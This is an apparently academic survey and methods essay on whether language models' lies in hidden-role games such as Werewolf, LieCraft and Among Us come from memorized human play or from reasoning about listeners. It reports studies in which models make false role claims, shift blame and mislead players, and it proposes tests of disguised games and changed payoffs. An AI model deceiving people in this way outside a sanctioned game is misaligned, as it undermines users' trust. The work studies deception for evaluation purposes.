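The cause of the confused play in their examples is hard to identify. One player defended staying silent at night, when nobody is allowed to speak. Another called a player's silence suspicious before that player had a chance to speak. These could be habits from other versions of the game, but a model that had lost track of the game could make the same mistakes. A better test would use a rule that differs between known versions. For example, some groups forbid the Guard (another name for the Doctor) to protect the same person twice in a row. If the prompt allows this and a model keeps saying it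 is forbidden, the model has probably learned the other version.

Du and Zhang also wrote a yes-or-no quiz about their own rules. GPT-4 scored 85% on it, and ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller model, scored 58%. That kind of quiz measures how well a model understands the rules being used. To measure what a model has read about the game, the experimenter has to leave the rules out of the prompt and ask about conventions that the model could not work out from the rules.

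### Text from games played by machines

Recent models could have read games played by other models rather than by people. The dataset behind *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* consists entirely of Werewolf games among seven language models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes 35 Mafia games played by models. Researchers also print extracts from such games in their papers, and text from papers is known to end up in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traced some of the test questions it found in web corpora to blogs and papers that had quoted them as examples.

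A model that read these games could have learned a false Seer claim from another model, which may in turn have learned it from people. An experimenter who finds a match should therefore record who wrote the source and when. A match with a forum thread from 2010 points to human play, but a move in a transcript from 2026 could have originated with either people or a model. Testing a model trained without the game avoids this problem but requires training one for the purpose.

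### How to read a matched phrase

Suppose a model playing Goran answers Ana's accusation with "I didn't want to come out this early, but I'm the Seer. I checked Dev last night and he's clear." A search finds the words before "I'm the Seer" in 12 training documents, nine of them Mafia threads. These matches don't by themselves show that the model lied because forum players had lied in the same words.

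The experimenter should first check whether the model copied from the current game. If Ana had used the same opening a minute earlier, Goran may have copied her. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which Villagers repeated their Seer's speech word for word and then voted out a Werewolf. In a game of Chameleon, where one player has to hide that they don't know the secret word, the same model repeated another player's clue and accusation, and the group threw out an innocent person. Copying from the current game can be an effective way to deceive, even if the model takes nothing from forum archives.

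The length of the match matters too. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary human writing with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. At each point in the writing, they measured the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in the corpus. The median run was six tokens and the average about eight, so a match on "but I'm the Seer" means almost nothing. Goran's opening is about 11 tokens long, only a little longer than a match one would expect by chance.

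The next step is to compare the false claims with honest ones. If 40 of the model's 100 false Seer claims and 38 of its 100 true ones contain a match at least this long, the model seems to have a usual way of announcing that it is the Seer, whether or not it is lying.

Even a genuine match with a forum thread is only weak evidence that the model is following a script, because a model that reasons about beliefs also has to get its wording from somewhere. Suppose a match turns up 50% of the time if the model follows a script and 40% of the time if it reasons about beliefs. An experimenter who started out thinking the two equally likely should then put the probability of a script at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. The match does suggest that the model may have picked up this wording from Mafia threads. The evidence for a script would be much stronger if the model also copied a detail that makes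 no sense in the current game, such as the result of a second night's check on the first morning.

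## Disguising the game and renaming the roles

If a model claims to be the Seer only because accused players do so in Werewolf forum threads, it should stop making such claims when the same game is disguised. An experimenter can test this without seeing the model's training text. But the disguise is hard to design, because the model has to understand the new version without recognizing Werewolf.

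### The "pretty girl" test

Xu, Wang and colleagues ran the earliest known test of this kind in Werewolf, using GPT-3.5, in 2023. To test whether the model's strategic behavior came from its training data, they replaced the role names in the prompts. Some of the new names were irrelevant, such as "pretty girl" for "werewolf", and others had the opposite meaning. They reported that similar strategic behavior still appeared. However, they gave no counts of games or lies, published results only for the original names, and described no check of whether GPT-3.5 recognized the game.

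The standard of "similar strategic behavior" is also easy to meet. The paper sorts behavior into trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership. Confrontation includes the Werewolves' night attacks, which the rules require whatever the role is called. Camouflage includes a Werewolf's claim to be an ordinary Villager, an obvious thing for a hidden player to say. A false claim to be the Seer, under the role's new name, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report whether any occurred.

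Renaming the roles also left most of the game in place. The prompt still described the night attack, the nightly check of one player's role, the daily vote and each side's goal, so a model could have recognized Werewolf from the rules alone. It also contained some human advice on strategy, including a tip "not to reveal your own role casually unless you're cheating other players". Xu and colleagues say they left out tips about the behaviors they were studying, so GPT-3.5 may not have seen that one in this test. But their method had the model pick five questions from a prepared list and answer them before it spoke. A Werewolf's list included a question about which player might be the Seer "most threatening to us", which gave the model some help in deciding to discredit the Seer.

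The result is therefore evidence only against the crudest kind of script, one that depends on the word "werewolf" itself.

### Which words matter

New labels have completely changed how models play other games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma one step at a time. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In any single round, defecting scores more points whatever the other player does.

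Four models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves, answering without reasoning first. When the prompt named the game, the three larger models cooperated in every round. They still cooperated in about 90% of rounds or more when the prompt didn't name the game, and when the payoffs had different numbers but the same structure. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", their cooperation fell to 52%, 36% and 47%. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, instead changed its behavior when the game's name was removed, going from almost always defecting to cooperating about half the time.

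If experimenters had removed only the game's name, they would have wrongly concluded that the larger models' cooperation did not depend on wording. Xu and colleagues' test has the same weakness because they changed the role names but kept the rest of the prompt.

Removing the old labels did not make the larger models play well. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games with neutral labels. The best model played close to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, in 42% of these games, and the worst model did so in none. So a model that drops a habit when the game is disguised may not replace it with reasoning. The fixed cooperation also largely disappeared when the models could reason step by step before answering, so a test of quick answers may overstate how much a model depends on wording.

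In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested separately the effects of naming a famous experiment and of using its familiar content. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant hears several people give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants go along with them. Bose gave models either the lines or an equivalent task with invented symbols, and either named the experiment or called it a routine group task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed 83% of the time with lines and 39% with symbols. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in any version.

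Bose warns that the experiment's name might act as an instruction to conform, which is different from the model itself recognizing the experiment. The word "Werewolf" could have a similar effect, because it signals to the model that the other players expect lies.

### Tic-tac-toe as a river crossing

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, though on a much simpler game, tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý rewrote the game in four ways that preserve its game tree, the complete set of positions and the moves that connect them. The mildest disguise dropped the name and replaced X and O with B and W.

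In the second disguise, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit in a grid with rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A player who holds 2 and 7 threatens to take 6 and complete the top row. The third disguise adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. The fourth is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps, with each jump length available only once.

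Nine models played 100 games of each version against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Rada and Lisý measured how often a model chose a move that a perfect player could have made, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. They also counted how often summaries of the model's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. The table gives the median across the nine models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

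| Version | Summaries that named tic-tac-toe | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not applicable | 96% (88–100%) |
| B and W, no name | 94% (36–100%) | 96% (87–100%) |
| Three numbers adding up to 15 | 92% (58–100%) | 100% (89–100%) |
| Three numbers adding up to 30 | 44% (26–83%) | 99% (78–100%) |
| River crossing | 74% (19–98%) | 95% (70–100%) |

Most models recognized the game under the two mild disguises. Models recognized it much less often under the harder ones, but most played about as well as before. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries when the numbers had to add up to 30, but 99% of its moves were optimal. Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that the models were working out their moves during play. They caution that a model that recognizes the game may still draw on memorized strategy, and that a model may recognize the game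 without saying so, so the recognition rates are minimums.

Some of the results suggest that recognition helped. In the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in 19% of summaries, and its share of optimal moves fell from 96% to 70%. Qwen 3.5 named it in 44%, and its share fell from 95% to 72%. These were the two lowest recognition rates for the story and the two largest drops in play. But the story may also have been harder to follow. GPT-5.4, which played it almost perfectly, wrote about 3,600 tokens per move, compared with about 800 in the original. In some of that extra text, the model could be translating the story back into a familiar grid. Telling these explanations apart would require testing how well each model understood the rules and comparing its moves when it recognized the game and when it didn't.

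Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, and nobody has to lie. A computer can calculate a best move in every position, whatever the opponent believes. So the experiment shows how to build and check a disguise, but not whether a model would still bluff in a disguised game.

### A new game in ten settings

LieCraft, the hidden-role game that Olson and colleagues designed to avoid memorized strategies, does include lying. Before each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be a Cooperator or a Defector. Only Defectors learn what everyone chose. During a mission the players pass around a hand of cards, and each secretly plays one that helps or harms the group. They see the five cards in shuffled order, discuss who played what, and vote on whether to continue. At the end the Cooperators can accuse someone. A Defector can blame a failure on the draw, because five players who are all trying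 to help still have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards through bad luck.

The same rules appear in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital, an insurance company and a police force. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games, with at least 30 per model in each setting. Nobody assigned the models a side, so the experiment measured how often they chose to deceive as well as how well they did it.

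Their choices depended heavily on the setting. Averaged over the 12 models, the share of Cooperator choices ranged from 54% in the finance setting to 86% in the insurance setting. Qwen2.5 cooperated 12% of the time in the fantasy quest but 95% in insurance. Gemma3-27B cooperated every time in insurance and 12% of the time in policing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time in eight settings, but only 76% in the fantasy quest and 74% in the criminal setting, where the Defectors are undercover police. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, cooperating 13% to 29% of the time in every setting.

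A player who cared only about points would have no reason to choose differently in a hospital and a fantasy quest. A model that does choose differently may be following a script, but it may also be less willing to harm patients than imaginary adventurers. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models without their trained tendency to refuse requests. Gemma and DeepSeek then defected much more often, which suggests that part of their cooperation came from safety training. Moving Werewolf into a hospital could likewise reduce lying for reasons unrelated to imitation.

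The 12 models are very unlikely to have recalled LieCraft tactics verbatim, because they could not have read guides to a game that did not yet exist. (Later models could have, because the code is now public.) But the game's structure resembles that of Avalon, a popular board game that Olson and colleagues list among those with many guides online. In Avalon, players also secretly help or sabotage missions, and most of the saboteurs know one another. Advice such as "blame the player before you" works equally well in both games. Olson and colleagues do not describe checking whether the models recognized a familiar game, so their results do not show how often a model thought of Avalon or Werewolf while it played.

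GPT-4o sorted the Defectors' successful deceptive speech into types, and its labels agreed well with those of people on 100 examples. Most of this speech used the general tactics of influencing the discussion or shifting blame. Outright falsehoods made up 9% of it for one DeepSeek model and at most 1% for each of the other 11. LieCraft has no equivalent of the Seer, so the models had no occasion to make the false role claim that is common in Werewolf. The experiment is evidence that models can deceive in a game they have not seen before, but it doesn't show whether they carried over general strategies from other games or reasoned about what the Cooperators believed.

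A newer game is less like Werewolf. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't have to share it, and anyone who enters the fourth loses a point. One player knows which room to avoid, and nobody is told to deceive. Eight recent models each played the informed player in 49 games. Claude Opus 5 proposed the bad room to another player in 90% of its games. Across all eight models, 73% of games involved deception, though this figure includes games where the informed player merely kept quiet. The rate was only 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model can evidently mislead others without a hidden role or an accusation to trigger it, although it could also have learned from stories to send a rival the wrong way.

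### How to disguise Werewolf

Nobody appears to have run a disguised game of Werewolf with both a recognition check and a comprehension check. Such an experiment could start at the point where Ana, the Seer, has accused Goran, a Werewolf, and six of the seven players are still alive. The experimenter would fix everything the other players have said, as Bose did with the other participants in the conformity experiment, and have the model write Goran's reply 100 times in each version of the game. Complete games would be less useful for comparison because they would soon diverge.

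One disguise could have seven players each operate a weather station. Two stations secretly run on the wrong clock, and their operators know about each other. Every evening the pair take one station offline. One operator has a tester that can check another station's clock, and one can shield a station from the pair. Every morning the operators exchange messages and vote to take a station offline. The pair win when they equal the other remaining operators in number. In this version, Ana says that she tested Goran's station and found its clock wrong. Goran's equivalent of a false Seer claim is to say that he has the tester.

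The setting is deliberately dull, so that a model has no more reason to avoid lying than it has in a party game. It also removes the village, the night, the killing and the role names. The rules of every version, including the original, should explicitly allow players to make false statements, because otherwise only the version named "Werewolf" would imply that they may.

The experiment needs several disguises, because a model may handle one well and another badly, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did with tic-tac-toe. A second version could use seven players with red and blue cards, and a third could use a committee choosing where to build a library. Intermediate versions that change only the title or only the role names would help show which words affect play. The experiment should also include a version of the original as long as the disguised ones, since a longer prompt could make any model play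 worse.

The experimenter asks whether the game resembles any the model knows only after the model has replied, because asking earlier might prompt it to draw on Werewolf. The experimenter should first ask an open question, then offer a list of games, and also search any visible reasoning for words such as "Mafia". Answers that name other games, such as "Avalon", need their own category, because a model could borrow tactics from those games too. Some models may say "Werewolf" about almost any group game, so the experimenter should ask the same question about an invented game with no hidden roles.

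Models will probably recognize a disguised game often. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) had six recent models read the instructions of published simulations and guess the purpose of each. The models guessed wrong only 8.9% of the time for social deduction games, compared with about 35% for simulations in general. Guessing a simulation's purpose is easier than naming a disguised game, but the result suggests that renaming a few roles will not fool current models.

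The comprehension check should use separate copies of the model, so that the questions don't give hints to the copy that plays. The experimenter could ask who can test a clock, or how many more stations the pair must take offline to win if the operators vote out Ana (one, because that would leave two against two). After the model playing Goran replies, the experimenter should also ask it whether it holds the tester. If it answers yes, its claim was a mistake about the rules or its role and should not count as a lie.

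### Reading the results

Suppose the model makes the false claim in 70 of 100 replies in the original game and in 42 of 100 in the weather-station version. We could learn little from this drop alone. Suppose also that the model recognized Werewolf in 60 of the disguised cases and made the claim in 36 of them (60%), but made it in only 6 of the other 40 (15%). The lie would then seem to depend largely on recognition. If the counts were instead 25 of 60 and 17 of 40, both rates would be about 42%, and the drop would need another explanation, such as confusion about the new rules.

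Even the first pattern would not prove that recognizing the game caused the false claim. The model may have reasoned more in some runs, and the extra reasoning could have led to both the recognition and the claim. A better test would be to tell the model, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, that the game is Werewolf under other names. If false claims rise sharply in that half, the name must matter, because nothing else differs between the halves. The name could still have this effect either by cueing a script or by suggesting useful strategies.

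Recognizing a study does not show that a model used what it remembered about it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reran well-known behavioral studies on language models and checked whether the models identified them. In a trust game, two models usually identified the study but did not behave like its human participants. In a different study, one of these models reproduced the human result without identifying the source.

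The combinations of results would support the following readings:

| False claim in the disguised game | Original game recognized? | Rules understood? | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Usually | Yes | The model may be translating the game back and following a Werewolf script |
| Continues | Rarely | Yes | Evidence against recall and scripts tied to Werewolf's vocabulary |
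| Mostly stops | Rarely | Yes | Evidence for a script, unless the new setting makes lying less acceptable |
| Mostly stops | Usually | Yes | Particular words may trigger the lie, as "Cooperate" triggered cooperation |
| Continues or stops | Either | No | No conclusion about imitation |

The second row would be the strongest result against imitation, but a general strategy such as claiming whatever role the accuser claims would work in the weather-station version too. A model can also still follow a script in the disguised game if an accusation triggers it, because Ana accuses Goran in every version. To detect such a script, the experimenter has to change the payoffs so that the usual answer to an accusation loses.

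## Changing the incentives so that the usual move loses

In ordinary Werewolf, a Villager can do well just by voting against whoever looks most suspicious. Suppose Goran hesitates when the others question him. Chloe may vote against him because she has learned that Werewolves hesitate. Or she may reason that a Villager would have no story to invent, so the hesitation suggests that Goran is making one up. She casts the same vote either way. This is the cue-sufficiency problem that Mittal describes. With only two sides, a player can often win by reading cues without thinking about anyone's motives.

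*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), a study of nine-player Werewolf, warns that win rates are also noisy. An experimenter learns more by changing the payoffs so that the habitual move loses. Unlike disguising the game, changing the payoffs can make a different move best without changing the wording.

### Triadic Werewolf

Mittal's version of the game, Triadic Werewolf, has ten players: six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and a Jester. The Jester wins, and everyone else loses, if the others vote it out. It loses if the Werewolves kill it at night or if it survives to the end. The village wins by getting rid of both Werewolves. The Werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the other survivors, not counting the Jester. Mittal left out the Seer, whose nightly checks would have given the village more reliable evidence than cues.

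A player who looks suspicious is now either a Werewolf, whom the village should vote out, or the Jester, whom it should leave alone. The Jester has to look like a Werewolf to the Villagers, but look ordinary enough to the real Werewolves that they don't recognize it and protect it from the vote.

The Werewolves can identify the Jester more easily than the village can, because they know each other. If a third player looks guilty, that player must be either the Jester or an innocent member of the village. Suppose a Villager has died in the night, leaving two Werewolves, the Jester and six members of the village. The Jester has an 80% chance of looking very suspicious, and each of the six has a 10% chance. If exactly one of these seven players looks very suspicious, the odds that it is the Jester are 0.8 × 0.9 to 6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or six to one. A Werewolf who helps vote that player out will therefore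 lose the game immediately six times out of seven. The Werewolves' votes also matter, because voting someone out takes five of the nine votes.

### Who won

Mittal ran 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The same model played every seat in each game. In half of the games, the Jester could read lessons from its earlier games. Each row of the table covers ten games, and the last column counts the games in which at least one Werewolf voted for the Jester in the first vote of the first day.

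| Model | Lessons | Village won | Werewolves won | Jester won | Werewolf voted for Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Overall, the Jester won 55% of the games, the village 37% and the Werewolves 8%. Players who only followed cues would produce similar results. On a suspicion scale from 0 to 1, the other players rated the Werewolves' first-day statements 0.70, the Jester's 0.72 and the Villagers' 0.31. If a village voted out its three most suspicious players in random order, the Jester would win unless it was voted out last. Ignoring night kills, the Jester would therefore win two thirds of the games and the village one third.

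GPT-4.1's Werewolves did worst. In all 13 games where their Jester spoke on the first day, they helped vote it out that day. In the other seven, the Jester never spoke, and the Werewolves killed it at night. Mittal counts these night kills as self-sabotage too, which brings GPT-4.1's total to 19 games out of 20. That seems too harsh, because the night kills are much weaker evidence of a mistake than the first-day votes. Killing the Jester does use up a night, since it doesn't count towards the number the Werewolves have to match, but it also removes the danger that the village will vote the Jester out. The Werewolves' instructions mentioned it as an option, and their only win came in a game where they had done it.

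### Without the Jester, and with shuffled roles

To check whether GPT-4.1 was simply bad at Werewolf, Mittal had it play 11 games with an ordinary Villager in place of the Jester. The village won all of them, compared with 35% of matching games with the Jester. A village that votes at random would win about 30% of games with two Werewolves among ten players, if the Doctor never saves anyone. GPT-4.1's Villagers therefore got a lot of useful information from the cues when only Werewolves looked guilty.

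The drop from 100% to 35% isn't due to bad reasoning alone. A player who wins by looking guilty makes the game harder for any village, however well it reasons, and Mittal had no human players for comparison. The control is also weak evidence about the Werewolves, because they hardly ever won with or without the Jester.

In the main games, the same player name always belonged to the Jester, so the models might have been reacting to the name. Mittal therefore ran GPT-4.1 again with roles shuffled before each game. Without lessons, the Jester won 62.5% of 32 games. With lessons, it won 93% of 30, and the village's share of wins fell from 28% to 3%. Werewolves also still voted against the Jester on the first day in 93% of the games with lessons, which a habit tied to one name can't explain.

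### What the Jesters learned

After each game in the learning condition, the model reviewed the game and wrote short notes on what the Jester should do or avoid. The next game's Jester received all the notes so far. The three models wrote 141 notes in the main games.

Imitating a Werewolf came up in 71% of DeepSeek's notes and in about 2% or fewer of the other models' notes. One DeepSeek note advised voting against someone other than the main suspect to look "wolf-like", but only once the main suspect was gone, to avoid seeming to side with the village. GPT-4.1's notes favored looking erratic, for example by quickly accusing several players. Llama's advice was vaguer. One of its notes was about redirecting suspicion to avoid becoming the center of attention, which is good advice for a Werewolf but bad advice for a Jester. This could be a Werewolf habit surviving in a role where it loses,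 but the note may have come from the list of things to avoid.

Mittal also counted the notes that contrast two impressions, such as looking like a Werewolf without looking like a Villager. These made up 15% of DeepSeek's notes, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. DeepSeek's Jester also improved the most, from three wins to seven. Mittal takes the contrasts as a sign that DeepSeek understood the three-way incentives.

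There are several reasons to doubt this. A program picked out the contrasts by searching for set phrases. When two language models repeated the count, they ranked the three models in the same order but agreed with the program on individual notes no more than chance would predict. The Jester was already instructed to seem like a Werewolf and not like a Jester, so DeepSeek's best notes partly restate its instructions. DeepSeek's results also didn't improve as the notes accumulated. Its Jester won four of its first five games with the notes and three of the last five. Llama's Jester rose from two wins to four, but it improved by the same amount without notes. The notes may have helped, since GPT-4.1's Jester did much better with them in the larger shuffled run, but they are poor evidence of how a model chose its moves.

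### What the failure shows

The Werewolves' votes look like a habit that persists after it has stopped helping them, as we would expect if the models were following a script. The votes are good evidence that these models reasoned poorly about motives, but not that they copied the habit from human games. A model could derive the obvious policy of voting against the most suspicious player from the rules of ordinary Werewolf, without having read any forum threads.

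Human players already know the Jester. It appears in Town of Salem, a popular online version of Mafia, and Town of Salem Wiki has advice on when a townsperson should pretend to be one. In many human games, the Werewolves can still win after the Jester does. According to werewolf.chat's *Jester*, a Jester wins alongside the normal winners, and play continues after the village votes it out. The rules of a forum game, *Werewolf Town of Salem Werewolf II (Town Wins)*, also let the Jester win together with any side. A Werewolf in such a game can safely help vote the Jester out, which leaves one fewer player in the way. A model that had learned Jester play from these games could therefore make the mistake Mittal observed.

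Other versions that people play have nearly the same payoffs as Triadic Werewolf. In EHR Wiki's *Jester*, which describes a modified version of the video game Among Us, the Jester wins alone. So does the Fool, a similar character in an online Mafia game, except when its elimination also gives the Mafia a majority. The guide *Fool Role* advises the Fool to seem suspicious enough that the Mafia want to keep it alive, but not so suspicious that its aim is obvious. A model that had read this guide could have played both the Jester and the Werewolves well by following it. Neither success nor failure at Triadic Werewolf therefore rules out that a model had seen such advice.

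Another problem is that the instructions warned every role except the Jester about voting for someone who looks too suspicious. Mittal argues that this makes the failure worse, because the models had been given the rule and didn't apply it. But a Werewolf could have avoided the Jester just by following the warning, without reasoning about motives, so success would have been little evidence of such reasoning. The instructions also told Werewolves to blend in and think like a Villager, which gave them a reason to vote with the majority.

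It's also unclear how much the Werewolves could have known. DeepSeek read the public transcripts afterwards and identified the Jester 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing among four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts separates a Jester from a Werewolf, though a better reader might have found a difference. If there is none, even a Villager who reasoned perfectly about motives couldn't have told the two apart from the transcripts, but a Werewolf could still use its knowledge of who its partner was.

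Each condition had only ten games, so seven Jester wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Because one model played every seat, a high rate could mean that its Jester was persuasive or that its Werewolves were careless. Mixing the models, such as seating DeepSeek's Werewolves with GPT-4.1's Jester, would help separate these explanations.

### Newer models and other games

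All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Research on other games is only a rough guide to how they would do. In *SocialGym* (2026), a tournament among ten models, GPT-5-mini was one of the two best players overall, but in the bargaining games it accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. *SocialGym* suggests that current training may improve theory of mind, which helps in hidden-role games, more than it improves strategic play in games like bargaining. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models trained to reason did better than the others when analysis made the best move obvious, but they struggled to work out an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. A Werewolf facing a Jester has to work out another player's aims, so stronger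 reasoning might not be enough.

There is also some evidence that models respond to incentives. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma often reasoned about what their opponent was likely to do and how long the tournament would last, which affects whether cooperation is worthwhile.

A model can also fail on new payoffs because the calculation is too hard. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that models often recall the textbook answers to famous games, and uses newly drawn payoffs to prevent this. The success rate was 83% when each player had three options and the prompt was padded to the length of a twelve-option prompt, but 7% when each player had twelve real options. A payoff test for Werewolf should therefore keep the arithmetic simple.

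### A scoring rule that forum threads are unlikely to contain

Random payoffs would also make it much harder for a model to rely on remembered games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) drew payoffs at random between 0 and 10 for some of its games, and an experimenter could do something similar in the seven-player game.

Ana, the Seer, has again accused Goran, and his usual reply would be to claim to be the Seer. The game now ends with that day's vote. Goran scores 0 if the players vote him out, and 6 if they vote out nobody or anyone other than him or Ana. If they vote out Ana, he scores x, a number between −10 and 10 that the experimenter draws anew for each game. Only Goran sees the scoring, so it can't affect how the others vote. His own vote has to match his speech.

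Suppose Goran can either claim to be the Seer or dismiss Ana's claim as a Villager's clumsy bluff and accuse Dev. If he claims to be the Seer, he expects a 60% chance that Ana is eliminated, a 30% chance that he is, and a 10% chance of some other result. If he accuses Dev, he expects those chances to be 10%, 50% and 40%. Claiming to be the Seer is then worth 0.6x + 0.6 points on average, and accusing Dev is worth 0.1x + 2.4.

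| Points if Ana goes (x) | Claim to be the Seer | Accuse Dev | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 | Claim |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | Claim |
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Accuse Dev |
| −10 | −5.4 | 1.4 | Accuse Dev |

The two replies are equally good at x = 3.6. A model following a script would make the claim about as often at −10 as at 10. A model with a simple rule, such as "go after whoever is worth the most points", would switch at 6, because Dev is worth 6. Between 3.6 and 6 that rule gives the wrong answer, because it ignores that the claim also makes Goran safer. So if a model made the claim in 80 of 100 replies at x = 10, in 75 at x = 5 and in 10 at x = 0, both the script and the simple rule would be poor explanations.

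The experimenter should ask separate copies of the model to explain the scoring and to forecast the vote after each reply. A model that misunderstands the scoring can't be tested this way, and the correct switching point depends on its forecasts. If the model expects the claim to remove Ana only 30% of the time and Goran 60% of the time, it should keep accusing Dev until x reaches 9. The prompt must not supply these percentages, because the test would then measure only arithmetic. A model that switches at the point its own forecasts imply has taken the listeners' reactions into account, though its forecasts may describe villagers in general and ignore what Boris, Chloe and Dev each know.

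## Testing whether a lie depends on what listeners know

To test whether a lie depends on what a particular listener knows, an experimenter needs to measure what each listener believes, then change what one listener knows and see whether the lie changes.

### Recording beliefs before and after a discussion

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes AmongUs-X, which measures players' beliefs in a text version of the video game Among Us. Four or five "crewmates" move between rooms doing tasks while one or two "impostors" try to kill them. When someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and then vote. The software logs where everyone has been, so it can check any alibi.

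Belief elicitation means asking each player at fixed moments how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. AmongUs-X does this twice in every meeting, before anyone speaks and again just before the vote, so a change between the two answers should come from the discussion. Each model writes down a probability for every other player. For the 11 models with downloadable weights, AmongUs-X also compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word after a question about whether a given player is the impostor. This second method depends less on what the model chooses to report.

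Two of the measures matter most here. One is how well a player identifies the impostors:

detection skill = 1 − average of (b − y)²

Here b is the player's belief that another player is an impostor, and y is 1 if that is true and 0 if it is false. The average covers all the other players. The second measure is how far an impostor lowers suspicion of itself:

deceptive efficacy = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

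This average covers the surviving crewmates. Suppose three crewmates estimate the chance that the impostor is guilty at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 before the discussion, and at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 after it. The first two estimates fell by 0.2 and 0.05 and the third rose by 0.1, so the impostor's deceptive efficacy is 0.05. If the crewmates had ended at 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, it would be −0.15. The average can hide the change that decides the game. In the first case, the impostor may still lose if the third crewmate, who became more suspicious, has the deciding vote.

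### Changing minds and winning games

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,920 games, one model controlled every player. In the rest, one model controlled the impostors and another controlled the crewmates.

When the models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative deceptive efficacy, meaning that crewmates on average left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor than before. The impostors still won about 26% of these games.

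| Model | Games won as impostor | Deceptive efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | −0.023 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | −0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | −0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (reasoning) | 25% | −0.123 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16% | −0.167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | −0.112 |

Mirakhor describes impostors' wins in these games as essentially unrelated to deceptive efficacy, but the thesis also reports a correlation of +0.65 between the two. That correlation is hard to interpret because the same model played both the impostors and the crewmates in each game. Llama-3.2-3B had the worst detection skill, so its impostors may have won because its crewmates were easy to fool.

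The games between different models are a better test. In those games, the correlation between a model's rating as an impostor, based on wins, and its deceptive efficacy was only +0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.42). Two other rating systems gave +0.19 and +0.17. Crewmates' ratings had a correlation of +0.81 with their detection skill. Impostors' ratings were more closely related to a score that combines kills and survival (+0.47), as expected, since impostors win by killing and surviving. The number of impostors also greatly affected win rates in self-play, where a single impostor won 6.5% of games against four crewmates and a pair won 54%.

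An impostor's win rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the impostor changed anyone's mind. The data do not support Mirakhor's stronger conclusion that impostors win without ever deceiving anyone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average change in suspicion was −0.005 across 311 measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.150, so suspicion must have fallen in some meetings and risen in others.

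The measure also compares suspicion after the discussion with suspicion before it, but the more relevant comparison is with how suspicious players would have been without the lie. Suppose a witness reports a killing, and suspicion of the impostor would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 if the impostor said nothing. With a good lie, it rises only to 0.6. The impostor's deceptive efficacy is −0.3, even though the lie left suspicion 0.3 lower than silence would have. An experimenter could correct for this by replaying the meeting with a neutral statement in place of the lie.

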